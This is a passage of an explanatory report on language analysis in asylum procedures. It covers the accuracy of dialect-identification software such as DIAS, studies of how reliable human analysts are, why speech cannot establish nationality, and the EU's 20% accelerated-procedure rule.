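The first row comes from *ADI-20* (Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2025), which extended ADI-17 to 19 countries plus Modern Standard Arabic, again mostly with YouTube videos. Most of the model's mistakes were between close neighbours, such as Jordanian and Syrian or Bahraini and Emirati, as one would expect of a dialect continuum. Programs are getting better at classifying unfamiliar recordings, though the task is still hard. An earlier model scored only 39.24 on the same television dramas.

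*NADI 2025* (Talafha, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's first edition devoted to speech, with a dialect task covering eight countries. The winning team's system scored 78.33% on the validation data before the team trained it on any of the contest's recordings. Training on about 15 hours of those recordings raised the score to 98.08%, but the system then scored only 79.83% on the official test. The team does not explain the drop. Perhaps the validation clips shared speakers or programmes with the training clips, in which case much of the 20-point gain came from features that had little to do with dialect.

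The 2026 contest deliberately tested systems under unfamiliar conditions. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha et al., 2026) reports that the organisers collected new speech from 18 cities in six countries and told the teams only that the countries would be among the 20 labels in ADI-20. The best entry classified 56.15% of clips correctly, which is much better than guessing and nearly twice the score of the organisers' baseline. The organisers think the task may have been too difficult.

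The 2025 test shows that a high score on held-out recordings can be a poor predictor of accuracy on recordings made in other conditions. It does not show that DIAS is wrong about 44% of applicants. DIAS chooses among a few broad groups, so confusing Jordanian with Syrian would not count as an error. It also analyses at least two minutes of speech, while the test clips averaged about six seconds.

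One reason for these drops is that a program can learn to recognise the type of recording instead of the dialect. Sullivan and colleagues trained one model on dialects alone, and it scored 80.36 (F1) on dialect clips from Al Jazeera, although its training data came from YouTube. Another model, trained on the same dialects plus Modern Standard Arabic mostly from television, scored only 37.17, probably because it had learned to associate television sound with Modern Standard Arabic. The consortium tried to prevent this problem in its telephone collection by having callers for every language phone people in several countries, including the United States, so that no language would be tied to one telephone network.

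A program trained on only a few speakers of a dialect can also confuse features of their voices with features of the dialect. *Voice Conversion Improves Cross-Domain Robustness for Spoken Arabic Dialect Identification* (Abdullah, Baas and colleagues, 2025) found that converting training recordings into other voices improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of recording by up to 34.1%.

BAMF trained DIAS partly on its own Arabic recordings, which should help the program process speech recorded over office telephones. To measure how much this helps, BAMF would have to test DIAS on speakers and offices absent from the training data.

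## Why can speech not establish nationality?

People learn to speak from those around them, but a state's laws determine their nationality. In its 2004 guidelines for governments, the Language and National Origin Group, made up of nineteen linguists, argued that nationality is a political or bureaucratic characteristic with "no necessary connection to language", so language analysis cannot reliably determine it. An analyst can still sometimes draw reasonable conclusions about a speaker's country of socialisation, because the communities in which people grow up and live strongly influence how they speak.

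The group therefore wanted linguists to give evidence about speech and leave decisions about nationality to governments, which would weigh it with the other evidence in the case. The guidelines are thirteen years older than DIAS and were written with human analysts in mind, but the argument applies equally to software. A better analyst or program describes someone's speech more accurately, but the speaker's nationality depends on other facts.

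### From a dialect to a place of socialisation

Even the place of socialisation can be hard to infer, because many dialects cross borders. The group gives the example of ethnic Armenians in Armenia and Azerbaijan, who speak the same variety, Standard East-Armenian. An analyst can often work out the region where such a speaker grew up, but not the country.

Arabic dialects are unlikely to change abruptly at the border between Syria and Iraq either. A woman who has spent her whole life in a Syrian town on the Euphrates, close to Iraq, may speak more like people across the border than like people in Damascus. If she does, "Iraqi" is the correct choice among DIAS's five Arabic labels, but an officer who reads the label as a nationality will conclude that she is lying about being Syrian. A good dialect map could prevent this particular mistake by showing the officer that Iraqi speech extends beyond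 Iraq's border.

For dialects like these, the group says the analyst should be able to name in advance the features that reliably distinguish the regional varieties, and should have a way to get the speaker to produce them without distortion. The analyst should also be prepared to conclude that speech cannot answer the question if no such features exist or none occur in the recording.

DIAS doesn't fit these conditions well. Applicants describe a picture, whether or not this is likely to bring out a feature that distinguishes eastern Syrian speech from western Iraqi speech. The program also has no result for a dialect spoken on both sides of a border.

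Analysts may also expect purer speech than people normally produce. Many societies are multilingual, and families often use two or more varieties every day, which influence each other. Speakers also switch between varieties within a conversation, often without noticing. The group points out that in Sierra Leone, even a linguist may struggle to tell whether someone is speaking Krio, the country's creole, or Sierra Leonean English, and that the speakers themselves often don't separate the two. Such speakers may be unable to speak only Krio when asked. Similarly, an Iraqi woman who has lived for years with her husband's Syrian family may no longer speak an unmixed dialect.

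Speech also keeps changing after people leave home, and an interview may take place several years later. A Sudanese man who spent four years in Cairo on his way to Germany could have picked up enough Egyptian Arabic to affect the result. The officer wants to know where he grew up, but the recording shows how he speaks now.

People adapt to their listeners too. When an interpreter uses the standard dialect, speakers of a local dialect commonly shift towards it, deliberately or not, even if they don't speak it well. DIAS gives them less opportunity to shift, because they describe the picture without a conversation partner. But an interpreter has just passed on the instructions, and the applicant knows that an official wants the recording. Someone anxious to be understood might avoid the village words that would best show where they come from.

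An applicant who wants to deceive the authority might change their speech in the same way. According to the group, linguists have been unable to determine how far people can consciously control which variety they use. An unexpected dialect is therefore weak evidence of lying, since honest people also shift their speech, and speaking the expected dialect does not prove that an applicant is honest.

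Because of such uncertainties, the group wants analysts to express their confidence in words such as "likely" or "highly unlikely", and never as "95% certain". British reports do this, using a five-step scale that UK Visas and Immigration describes in guidance from August 2026. The scale runs from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely" and rates how well someone's speech fits the linguistic community they claim. Such wording avoids false precision but makes errors harder to measure, because "likely" could mean right six times in ten or nine.

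### How people acquire and lose a nationality

EU asylum law defines "country of origin" as the country of nationality or, for stateless people, of former habitual residence. Someone with more than one nationality has more than one country of origin. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning, in which the country someone comes from might be where they were born, where they grew up or where their family lives.

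EUAA's *Practical Guide on Nationality* (2025), written mainly for asylum officers, describes nationality as the legal bond between a person and a state. It quotes the legal scholar Hugo Storey, who calls nationality "not a physical or biological, but a legal fact". People acquire it in three main ways:

- by descent, from a parent who is a national;
- by birth on the state's territory, usually with further conditions, such as the parents' legal residence;
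- by naturalisation, for example after marriage or long residence.

Some states require people to know the national language before they can naturalise. This links language to nationality only loosely, since people can learn a language as adults and keep the accent they grew up with.

A person can be a national of a country they have never entered. Many states also confer nationality automatically at birth, even if nobody registers the birth and the family has no papers.

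A person's nationality can change while their speech stays the same, so a recording would not reveal the change. When a region becomes independent, its inhabitants may acquire a new nationality, or become stateless if they miss a deadline for confirming it. A government may strip a minority of its citizenship. Some states withdraw nationality from citizens who live abroad too long, and some people renounce theirs.

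Manzotti suggests questions that bear more directly on nationality than dialect does. Officers could ask about identity and travel documents, attempts to obtain them, the applicant's birthplace, the parents' nationality, and whether the applicant had access to rights that the state reserves for its nationals. EUAA adds that an authentic passport can establish nationality on its own, whereas a birth certificate helps only alongside other evidence. Officers also need to know the nationality law that applied at the relevant time and how officials apply it in practice, because a state may refuse to recognise people who qualify under its law.

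Applicants often lack this evidence for good reasons. Some governments deny documents to minorities, wars destroy administrative systems, and applicants may be afraid of the authorities they fled. An asylum office cannot officially settle an applicant's nationality either, since only the country concerned can declare who its nationals are. Officers must decide from statements and whatever else they can find. Language analysis is attractive here because almost everyone can provide a speech sample.

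### Right about the dialect, wrong about the nationality

Suppose DIAS labelled every recording correctly, and officers always worked out correctly where the speaker grew up. They would still get some nationalities wrong.

The Hazaras, an ethnic group, live in both Afghanistan and Pakistan and speak a form of Dari in both countries. A Hazara man from Quetta, in western Pakistan, might come from a family that holds Pakistani citizenship. DIAS would correctly label his speech as Dari, but an officer who associates Dari with Afghanistan could wrongly conclude that he is Afghan.

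His neighbour is also a Hazara and grew up on the same street, but his parents are Afghan refugees. If he acquired Afghan nationality from them and never became a Pakistani citizen, the officer will reach the right answer from the same label. The two men were socialised in the same place and may speak identically, so no analysis of their speech can reveal that their parents' nationalities differ.

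A more precise analysis would not solve this problem. Suppose an expert noticed words borrowed from Urdu and worked out that both men grew up in Pakistan. If the officer then treated both as Pakistani, the officer would correct the error about the first man but make a new one about his neighbour, so the number of wrong nationalities would not fall.

A similar problem can arise for the child of refugees in an Arab country, such as a man whose Iraqi parents fled to Jordan before his birth. He grew up in Amman and speaks like his classmates, so "Levantine" is the correct label and Jordan the correct place of socialisation. If he is Iraqi by descent and has no other nationality, his country of origin is Iraq, and the authority has to consider what would happen to him there. Yet when he truthfully says he is Iraqi, staff are likely to record that the DIAS report does not support his claim.

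He might also do badly on questions about Iraqi towns, schools and radio stations. His dialect and his poor local knowledge are both what one would expect of someone who has never lived in Iraq, but an officer could mistake them for two independent signs that he is lying. EUAA tells officers to adapt their questions for such applicants and ask about the family's migration, its contacts with other emigrants and its dealings with consulates.

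Such mistakes should be rare among people who fled directly from the country where they grew up as citizens, and are likely to be much more common among people whose families had already fled once. The error rate therefore depends on whom an authority tests, even if the software identifies everyone's dialect equally accurately.

### Mobile lives and fixed categories

The officials in these examples expect a person to have one country and one language that belongs to it. Jan Blommaert, a linguistic anthropologist who had signed the 2004 guidelines, criticised this expectation in *Language, asylum and the national order* (2009). He used the case of Joseph Mutingira, a Rwandan refugee whose asylum application the British Home Office had refused.

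Officials doubted that Mutingira came from Rwanda because he spoke poor Kinyarwanda, the country's main language, and the interpreter did not recognise him as a native speaker. According to *Summary of “Language, Asylum and the National Order” by Jan Blommaert*, a text from a university anthropology course, he had spoken English with his parents and siblings and had little schooling. His father restricted the children's lives. After attackers killed his father and siblings, he lived with an uncle and later went to prison. He had picked up some Kinyarwanda and some Runyankole, a language of south-western Uganda, from people around him and books.

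Blommaert argued that a person's linguistic repertoire, meaning the languages they know and how well they know each, reflects "a life, not just birth". Mutingira's poor Kinyarwanda was unusual for a Rwandan, but roughly what one would expect from the childhood he described. His speech might have made him more credible if the officials had compared it with his own account instead of with the speech of a typical Rwandan.

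Blommaert's article more broadly criticises what he called "modernist reactions to postmodern realities". Eades (2009), in *Comment on Jan Blommaert's 'Language, Asylum, and the National Order'*, quotes its central argument that states use these modernist frames to exercise power and control, although "more and more people no longer correspond to the categories". Language on the Move's *Asylum interviews as linguistic conflict zones* likewise describes a clash between the complex repertoires of people on the move and procedures that assume a nation corresponds neatly to a named language.

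Blommaert gave another example in an interview for Univers' *Application for asylum denied because of wrong language analysis*. Authorities had rejected refugees from Sierra Leone because they had French accents and the country's official language is English. But before its civil war, Sierra Leone had attracted many immigrants from the French-speaking countries around it, so someone could easily have grown up there with a French accent. Whether that person was also a national would depend on the law and the family's history.

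These cases show how the mistake happens, but not how often. Blommaert had advised on several asylum applications, and experts probably see difficult cases more often than routine ones. He counted Mutingira's case among the few successes, so the refusal was presumably reversed. He thought most similar cases failed for lack of expert support.

Blommaert wanted officials to connect an applicant's language with a personal history as well as a country. The applicant supplies that history, and a dishonest one could invent a childhood in Kuwait to explain a Gulf accent. But a detailed history gives officers more to check, such as dates, schools and the languages spoken at home. It also limits what the applicant can plausibly sound like. For example, someone who says they lived in Aleppo until they were 20 and spoke only Arabic there should not sound entirely Moroccan.

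UK Visas and Immigration still lists not speaking the expected language adequately as an example of a reason to doubt a claimed nationality, so an applicant like Mutingira could easily face a test today. But officers must tell the analysts about any circumstances that might influence the person's speech, whereas German staff usually know little about where a person has lived when they run DIAS.

### What speech can still contribute

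The 2004 group accepted that the country where a person was socialised is often also their country of origin. EUAA considers that long residence in a country does not prove nationality, but would normally be enough to make a claimed nationality credible if nothing suggests that the person is stateless or a national of another country. Speech can help to show that someone lived in a place for years, so it can indirectly support a claim of nationality.

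Manzotti disagrees, writing that neither language nor knowledge of a country's geography and traditions is evidence of nationality. This seems too strong. Evidence only has to make a conclusion more likely, and if most people who grew up in Syria are Syrian nationals, signs of a Syrian childhood make Syrian nationality more likely. But they cannot show whether a particular person is an exception.

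Manzotti's argument about how authorities use the results is stronger. EUAA itself has explained that language analysis reveals a place where the applicant has socialised, not the country of nationality as such. Yet Manzotti observes that asylum decisions generally use the results to determine nationality, openly or implicitly. The British guidance shows how easily this happens. The contractor's report is about a "linguistic community", but the instructions for officers refer to reports that provide "strong evidence of the nationality or national origin claimed". Officers must not base a decision on the report alone, which limits the harm, but they may still misunderstand what it is evidence of.

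The value of a result also depends on what the applicant has said. If someone claims to have lived in Aleppo until last year, a clear Maghrebi result is hard to reconcile with that account. A Levantine result would fit it but do little to show that the person is Syrian, because Lebanese and Jordanian people also speak Levantine Arabic. In both cases the recording tests a claim about where the person has lived. If the Maghrebi speaker then explained that she grew up in Morocco with Syrian parents, her dialect would no longer count against her being Syrian, although the officer might reasonably ask why she had said she lived in Aleppo.

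Language analysis comes closest to answering the legal question when a person is stateless. Residence is the main criterion for deciding the country of former habitual residence, and people often learn to speak in a country where they lived for a long time. An authority may use the same approach when it cannot establish an applicant's nationality after a proper investigation. But it must first establish that the person has no nationality or that nobody can determine it, and a dialect cannot show either.

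Speech can also be direct evidence of belonging to a linguistic group. In refugee law's list of reasons for persecution, "nationality" has a second, wider sense that includes membership of a group with a shared cultural, ethnic or linguistic identity. A person's command of a minority language may help to establish such membership. Authorities occasionally order language analysis to check whether someone belongs to a particular ethnic group, but DIAS's labels are too broad for this, since "Dari" covers both Hazaras and Tajiks.

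## How accurate are human analysts, and how do they defend the method?

Governments had people judge asylum seekers' origins from their speech long before BAMF had software for it. The practice dates from 1993, according to Wilson's thesis, *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* (2016). Human analysts have some advantages over DIAS because they can talk with the applicant, ask where the person has lived, and conclude that a recording does not settle the question. It is much harder to find out how often they are right.

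### An interview, a listener and a report

In Britain, a language expert from a private supplier, The Big Word, talks to the applicant by video call for 20 to 30 minutes. UK Visas and Immigration expects a provisional assessment about half an hour later. The full report follows within three working days if the speech fits the claimed origin, and within five if not. *Language analysis and contra-expertise in the Dutch asylum procedure* (Verrips, 2009) describes a less direct Dutch procedure, in which an immigration officer interviewed the applicant through an interpreter about subjects such as food, clothing and geography. A 45-minute recording typically contained only about 15 minutes of the applicant's speech.

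Agencies disagree about who should listen to the recordings. Germany and Switzerland have commissioned academic linguists. The Dutch immigration service and two Swedish companies, Sprakab and Verified, have used native speakers supervised by a linguist. The UK Supreme Court's *Secretary of State for Home Department v MN and KY* (2014), a judgment on two Somali asylum claims, describes Sprakab's method. A native speaker listens to the recording, notes features of interest and discusses them with a linguist. The two then decide whether the features reveal the speaker's origin and how sure they are, on a scale from "possibly" to "certainly". One analyst, identified only as EA20, was born in Mogadishu, had a law degree, had done 476 analyses and had last visited Somalia in 1990.

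The 2004 guidelines for governments reserved such judgements for qualified linguists, because untrained native speakers may not be able to analyse or explain what they hear. Defenders of using native speakers reply that linguists have never described many of the dialects in asylum cases in enough detail, and that a native speaker may notice things that no reference book contains.

Foulkes, French and Wilson (2019), in *LADO as forensic speaker profiling*, recount a criminal case in which an expert used both kinds of knowledge. In the 1970s, police in Yorkshire received a tape that they believed came from a serial killer. The dialectologist Stanley Ellis traced the voice to Sunderland, partly from its vowels. He suggested asking local people to help narrow down the area, and settled on the city's northern suburbs. The tape was a hoax, but when police caught the hoaxer in 2005, he lived within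 two miles of the area Ellis had identified. Ellis could draw on a national dialect survey for which he had done fieldwork, and few analysts of Somali or Swahili have anything similar.

The term "native speaker" can also be used broadly. Verrips notes that a single analyst might cover Swahili from Congo, Burundi, Somalia and Tanzania. In 2009 the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics accepted analysis both by trained native speakers under a linguist's supervision and by linguists with in-depth knowledge of the language. Since then the debate has mostly been about how the two groups should work together.

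Working together properly takes time. For a drugs case in Ghana, Foulkes's team in York and a Ghanaian linguist transcribed a one-hour recording, and the second draft alone took 13 working days of joint listening. Asylum agencies can't spend that long on a case. Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, calculate that Britain was paying about £252 per report. At the rates it paid other forensic experts, the one or two days that a typical speaker profile takes would have cost £700 to £1,400.

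### Tests with recruited speakers

An agency rarely learns whether it was right about an applicant. In an abstract for the *Workshop on Linguistic Analyses within the Asylum Procedure* (2008), organised by LINGUA, the Swiss government's language analysis unit, the linguist Lutz Rzehak wrote that it seems impossible to prove a result afterwards. He thought the only way to examine accuracy was to test speakers who are not seeking asylum.

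Wilson ran a test of this kind in 2009 and published revised results with Paul Foulkes in 2011. Forty-two listeners heard seven people speaking English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria, and judged how likely each was to be speaking Ghanaian English. Ghanaians with no training in linguistics were right 86% of the time. Academic phoneticians scored 81%, leaving out their "unsure" answers, and British linguistics students scored 68%. Professional origin analysts scored 50%, or 55% without the "unsure" answers.

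The professionals' score is even worse than it looks, because five of the seven voices were Ghanaian and a listener who answered "Ghanaian" every time would have scored 71%. But they were at a disadvantage. None of them knew these varieties, and they had to rely on short clips and a three-page guide to Ghanaian pronunciation, without a native speaker to consult. The result is a good reason not to let analysts work on unfamiliar varieties, but it doesn't show how accurate they are on the languages they normally handle.

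Wilson found no significant correlation between listeners' confidence and their accuracy, and the Ghanaian listeners were the most likely to express the highest confidence. Native speakers and phoneticians also seemed to listen for different things. The Ghanaians were wrong about one voice 44% of the time and the academics 10%, while for another voice the error rates were 11% and 40%. This supports using a team of both, though seven voices are too few to estimate how much more accurate a team would be.

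This test scored listeners on recognising a variety of English, using the recruited speakers' known backgrounds as the correct answers. It therefore measures the first inference, from speech to dialect, but not how well anyone can infer nationality or detect a speaker who is trying to sound like someone else.

There is little other evidence of this kind. Foulkes and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hedegard in which native speakers did at least as well as linguists who specialised in the language. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Shifting the Burden*, Hoskin still found "remarkably little directly relevant experimental work". Wilson had proposed a larger study to five agencies, but too few were willing to cooperate.

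### Applicants who later gave another origin

An amnesty gave the Dutch immigration service an unusual chance to check its work. In 2007 the Dutch parliament granted amnesty to a group of asylum seekers whose applications had failed, and some of them could then give their real identities without losing their status. Tina Cambier-Langeveld, a linguist at the service, compared these identities with the earlier language reports. The service could assess 124 cases. She published details of eight in which the applicant had also obtained a report from an outside expert. Wilson summarises them:

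| Claimed origin | Origin given later | Immigration service's report | Outside expert's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | Nigeria | Not South Sudan; Nigeria | Plausibly grew up in Sudan |
| Sierra Leone | Ghana | Not Sierra Leone | Not Sierra Leone; features of Nigerian Pidgin |
| Sierra Leone (two cases) | Nigeria | Not Sierra Leone; Nigeria, in one case only "possibly" | Likely Sierra Leone |
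| Azerbaijan (two cases) | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to determine |
| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Definitely Armenia | Hardly any doubt about Azerbaijan |
| Saudi Arabia | Jordan | Definitely not Saudi Arabia; definitely Iraq | Possibly Saudi Arabia |

The service rightly rejected the claimed origin in all eight cases and named the correct alternative in six. Only one outside expert correctly rejected the claim, and that expert was also the only native speaker of the language among them. Five others supported a false claim to some degree, and two reports left the question open.

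This is the best evidence that agency analysts can detect false claims, but it has a serious gap. Verrips, whose company De Taalstudio arranges outside reports for applicants, objected that all eight applicants had given a false origin and that the service had disbelieved all of them. An analyst who rejected everyone would also have scored eight out of eight. The 124 cases included some true claims, but we can't tell from these eight how often the service wrongly rejects an honest applicant, which is the more dangerous mistake.

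The linguist Helen Fraser objected instead that the outside experts did not meet the standards in the 2004 guidelines, so their failures do not discredit linguists who do. One expert is identified only as a "Professor of Armenian Studies". According to Wilson, Cambier-Langeveld replied in *Clarification of the issues in language analysis* (2012) that all the experts had training in linguistics, and that one of them, who wrote two of the reports, had played a key part in drafting the guidelines. That weakens Fraser's objection, but six experts are still a small sample of linguists.

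The study treated the identity that applicants gave after the amnesty as the truth. Cambier-Langeveld considered that identity clear beyond reasonable doubt, while Wilson could not tell whether anyone had investigated it further. Because the study compares speech reports with people's disclosed origins, it comes closer to testing nationality than the Ghanaian experiment does. But it can't show where a mistake arose. In the Jordanian case, the analyst may have misheard the dialect, or the applicant may have grown up among Iraqis and spoken like them.

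### When two experts hear the same recording

Another way to look for errors is to compare experts. Hoskin and colleagues cite an estimate by Verrips that agency reports and outside reports agree in only 30 to 60% of cases. They say the experts disagree about whether the speech supports the claimed origin at all, and also differ in how confident they are.

If at least one expert is wrong in every disagreement, between 20 and 35% of all the conclusions in these cases must be wrong, and more if two experts sometimes make the same mistake. The error rate is probably lower in ordinary cases, because applicants usually pay for a second report only after an unfavourable first one.

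Swahili speakers from Burundi show how such disagreements arise. Most Burundians speak Kirundi, but people in some neighbourhoods of Bujumbura speak mainly Swahili. Verrips describes cases in which a native-speaker analyst placed a recording in Tanzania while a linguist heard mostly Burundian features. The two sides also disagreed about how much Kirundi such a person should know. No published description of Burundian Swahili could settle the matter, so Gerard Tolsma of the Dutch service travelled to Bujumbura in 2008 to record people there. Better reference recordings can resolve such a dispute, but more training in phonetics alone would not.

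The Swiss unit tried to improve its reports by commissioning two researchers to examine the reasoning in them. They studied a large number of reports and drew up a checklist of the questions an analysis should answer and the evidence it needs, which the unit turned into an internal handbook. The researchers measured reports against standards of good argument, which a report could meet and still name the wrong region. They did not use the applicants' confirmed origins, so their study gives no accuracy figure for dialect, socialisation or nationality.

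### The practitioners' defence

Practitioners have a good answer to the charge that speech cannot establish nationality, because they do not claim that it can. BAMF told the 2008 workshop that its experts' reports establish a person's main socialisation, "not the citizenship". Sprakab's manager agreed before a British tribunal that linguistic analysis cannot determine nationality. On this view, an officer who draws the wrong conclusion about nationality from a correct report is responsible for the mistake.

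Hoskin and colleagues add that the analyst's usual task is verification, which means judging whether the speech fits the community the applicant claims. This is usually much easier than classification, where the analyst has to find the right community among all the possibilities. DIAS always classifies, and it chooses from the same few labels whatever the applicant has claimed. A human analyst who knows that a woman claims to come from Mogadishu can ask about things that people from Mogadishu normally say in a particular way.

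Analysts can also decline cases that speech cannot settle. Cambier-Langeveld argues that the nature of the task and the preselection of cases explain why her colleagues can reach fairly firm conclusions in most cases. This is a strength if agencies do turn down unsuitable cases. Because of this selection, their accuracy on the cases they accept would not carry over to a tool that tests almost everyone without papers.

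Critics think even the narrower question can be too simple. Matras (2023), in *LADO a conflict of paradigms*, emphasises mobility, multilingualism and "layered socialisation", in which people learn ways of speaking in several places. In an earlier study, which Hoskin and colleagues discuss, he reviewed 50 of Verified's reports on asylum seekers whom the Home Office had refused. One applicant, a 17-year-old, said he was Syrian but had some Egyptian features in his speech. He had left Syria at 13, lived in Egypt for two years and later shared a flat with an Egyptian. Matras considered his speech consistent with this history.

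Hoskin and colleagues reply that a suitable life story can explain almost any speech. They describe a woman who said that she had lived in Syria for 45 years and spoke only Kurmanji, a variety of Kurdish. An analyst for the Dutch government found non-native features in her Kurmanji. The outside expert's letter of instruction then mentioned that she "may have spoken Assyrian in her childhood", which was not in her original statements, and the expert used this to explain her accent. Hoskin and colleagues therefore want analysts to test only the main place of socialisation and to be cautious about later influences, whose effects they consider extremely difficult to verify.

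Both sides describe a real risk. Ignoring a person's history would penalise honest people who have moved around, while accepting every later explanation would make a false claim impossible to refute. An authority could reduce both risks by taking a full language history before the analysis and giving the same version to every expert. The experts could then check the person's speech against an account that nobody could change to fit the results.

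### Verbal scales and likelihood ratios

An expert also has to tell the authority how strong the evidence is. De Taalstudio lets its experts choose their own words but forbids percentages. Hoskin and colleagues collected conclusions that one such expert had written over several years, including "I am absolutely sure", "High probability" and a "charitable interpretation" of what the applicant knew about a place. A judge cannot easily rank these by strength. Hoskin and colleagues want a fixed scale, so readers can see which stronger or weaker conclusions the expert could have chosen.

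They also want experts to compare two hypotheses every time. Forensic scientists often express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here E is the evidence, such as a set of pronunciations. The top of the fraction is the probability of hearing E if the first hypothesis is true, and the bottom is the probability if the second is true. Suppose 90% of people from Damascus and 85% of people from Beirut have a certain pronunciation. That pronunciation fits a claim to be from Damascus very well, but the ratio is only about 1.06, so it barely helps to distinguish the two cities.

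British reports do not consistently make this comparison. The contractor first rates how likely the speech is to fit the claimed community, and considers an alternative only if that rating is unfavourable. Hoskin and colleagues criticised the same sequence in 2020, when Verified was using it. They argued that a favourable report also needs an alternative, because nobody can judge the strength of a good fit without knowing how well the same speech would fit another community.

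An advantage of numerical ratios is that researchers can check them. If an expert reports a ratio of 100, they can test on known speakers whether such ratios deserve that much trust. But to calculate a ratio, an analyst would need to know how common each feature is in both communities, and features often occur together, so multiplying their separate ratios could greatly exaggerate the evidence. Matras's public collection of Arabic recordings, a useful resource by the standards of the field, had three speakers of Syrian Arabic when Hoskin and colleagues reviewed it. With so little data, a precise ratio would mostly reflect the analyst's guesses. A fixed verbal scale with two stated hypotheses seems the better choice until researchers have recorded many more people.

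Even a well-founded likelihood ratio holds only for the hypotheses it compares. Suppose that certain features occur in the speech of 90% of people who grew up in Morocco and 1% of those who grew up in Syria. These features favour a Moroccan childhood over a Syrian one by 90 to 1. Suppose also that, among the people an authority tests, all the Moroccan nationals and one in ten of the Syrian nationals grew up in Morocco, and the other Syrian nationals grew up in Syria. About 9.9% of the Syrian nationals would then have these features (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1%), so the same recording would favour Moroccan nationality by only about 9 to 1. An officer who applied the first ratio to nationality would overstate the evidence about tenfold.

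### How authorities use the reports

MN and KY both said they came from Mogadishu and belonged to the Benadiri, a minority clan. Sprakab concluded that their speech came from Kenya. In KY's case, its staff analysed an 18-minute telephone call and reported that she spoke a variety of Somali found "with certainty" in Kenya and "with certainty not" in Somalia. The Home Office refused both claims, and the first judges to hear their appeals relied on the reports.

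The two applicants then appealed to a higher tribunal. In another case, that tribunal had just told judges that where a clear and reasoned analysis reached a conclusion of certainty or near certainty, they would need "little more" to decide whether a person's history was true. The judge who heard MN's and KY's appeals treated this guidance as more or less settling the matter.

The UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Carnwath wrote that the strength of the reasoning and expertise behind a conclusion matters, not how confidently experts express it. Judges therefore have to examine each report critically alongside the other evidence. He also criticised Sprakab's staff for commenting on more than language. They had written that KY's knowledge of her home area "sounds rehearsed for the occasion", which he thought more fitting for an advocate than an independent expert. MN's case went back to the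 tribunal, and KY won her appeal outright.

The court nevertheless found Sprakab's expertise and procedures acceptable in principle, and it allowed the company's analysts to remain anonymous if tribunals apply safeguards. It also asked for clearer explanations of how analysts link a dialect to a place, and insisted that applicants' own experts receive the recording. The judgment describes Sprakab's staff, training and supervision but cites no measured error rate. The manager's estimate that reports supported applicants in about 60% of cases does not measure accuracy, for the same reason that BAMF's share of supporting reports does not.

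KY's case also shows the limits of the practitioners' defence. Both sides agreed that she was entitled to asylum if she came from where she said, and that only the language report supported the refusal. Sprakab's analysts had assessed her speech, but their assessment in effect decided her claim.

Current British guidance reflects parts of the judgment. Officers must weigh each report according to its conclusion and reasoning, and give applicants a chance to explain an unfavourable provisional result. But UK Visas and Immigration presents the reports as evidence of nationality, and the published guidance gives no error rate for either speech or nationality. Officers therefore have to decide how much weight to give a "highly likely" conclusion without knowing how often such conclusions are wrong.

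## Would knowing nationality settle the risk of persecution?

Even if an asylum office knew every applicant's nationality for certain, it would usually still not know who is a refugee. A refugee must have a well-founded fear of persecution for one of the reasons listed in the 1951 Refugee Convention, such as religion or political opinion. The test depends on what the particular applicant has reason to fear. According to the handbook of UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, it replaced an earlier method that defined refugees by category, as people of a certain origin who lacked their country's protection.

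### Two people with the same passport

The applicant must be afraid, and the facts must support that fear. UNHCR considers a fear well-founded if the applicant can show, "to a reasonable degree", that staying in their country had become intolerable for one of the listed reasons, or would be if they returned. Past persecution is strong evidence of this, but people who fled before being persecuted can also qualify.

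Two Russian women who grew up on the same street can have the same nationality and accent but face different risks of persecution. One might be a nurse who has never taken an interest in politics and came to Europe for better pay. The police might be prosecuting the other for an offence against public order because she handed out leaflets against the government. The nurse would be an economic migrant, while the other woman's situation is almost exactly one that UNHCR gives as an example of how a criminal charge can be a means of persecution.

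The nurse's risk could change even if her nationality and opinions stayed the same. Under the EU's rules on who qualifies for protection, published by the Council of the EU, it doesn't matter whether applicants hold a political opinion if the persecutor believes they do. If the police mistook the nurse for her neighbour's accomplice, she might need protection too. People can also become refugees while abroad, for example when a new government takes power at home.

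Nationality comes closer to settling the risk of persecution when a danger threatens a whole group. In emergencies, states sometimes presume that every member of a displaced group is a refugee. In October 2024 the EU's highest court ruled on the Taliban's oppression of Afghan women, and ECRE's *Asylum statistics and the need for protection in Europe* (2026) describes the judgment as establishing a general risk of persecution. Positive decisions for Afghan women and girls rose from 20,365 in 2024 to 47,815 in 2025, while those for Afghan men and boys remained stable. Even here, an officer would need to know an applicant's sex as well as their nationality.

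EU countries also grant subsidiary protection to people who don't meet the refugee definition but face serious harm, such as torture or a threat to their lives from indiscriminate violence in a war. These claims depend heavily on conditions in the country, which can differ by region. If the danger comes from a local militia, the authority must consider whether the applicant could safely settle elsewhere in the country. The applicant's home region may then be more informative than nationality.

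Officers nevertheless need to know nationality, because it determines which country's dangers they must examine. UNHCR requires the fear to relate to the country of nationality, since people who are safe there can be expected to seek that country's protection. A Jordanian woman who fled persecution in Syria, where she had lived for years, is not a refugee if she can live safely in Jordan. If she were Syrian, the same history could entitle her to asylum.

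### The 20% rule

Since 12 June 2026, nationality has also determined how quickly an EU country examines many claims. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024) requires an accelerated procedure for applicants from countries with an EU-wide protection rate of 20% or lower. The rate is the share of first decisions that granted refugee status or subsidiary protection in the latest yearly data.

Peers (2026), a law professor, explains in *Asylum Pact 2.0* that authorities have three months for an accelerated case instead of the usual six. The regulation allows exceptions:

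- The authority finds that the situation in the country has changed significantly since the data came out.
- The applicant belongs to a category of people for whom the low rate is not representative. This might apply to a gay man from a country that most applicants leave to find work.
- The case is too complex for a quick examination, in which case the authority may move it to the regular procedure.

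Applicants covered by the 20% rule generally face a border procedure if they apply at the EU's external border, after crossing it without permission, or after being rescued at sea. They have to live near the border or in another designated place, and the law does not yet treat them as having entered the country. The procedure can last up to 12 weeks, including any appeal. Most unaccompanied children are exempt, and so are people whose medical or other special needs the authority cannot meet in those places. Countries may stop applying the procedure to people covered by the 20% rule once they have filled their share of 30,000 places across the EU.

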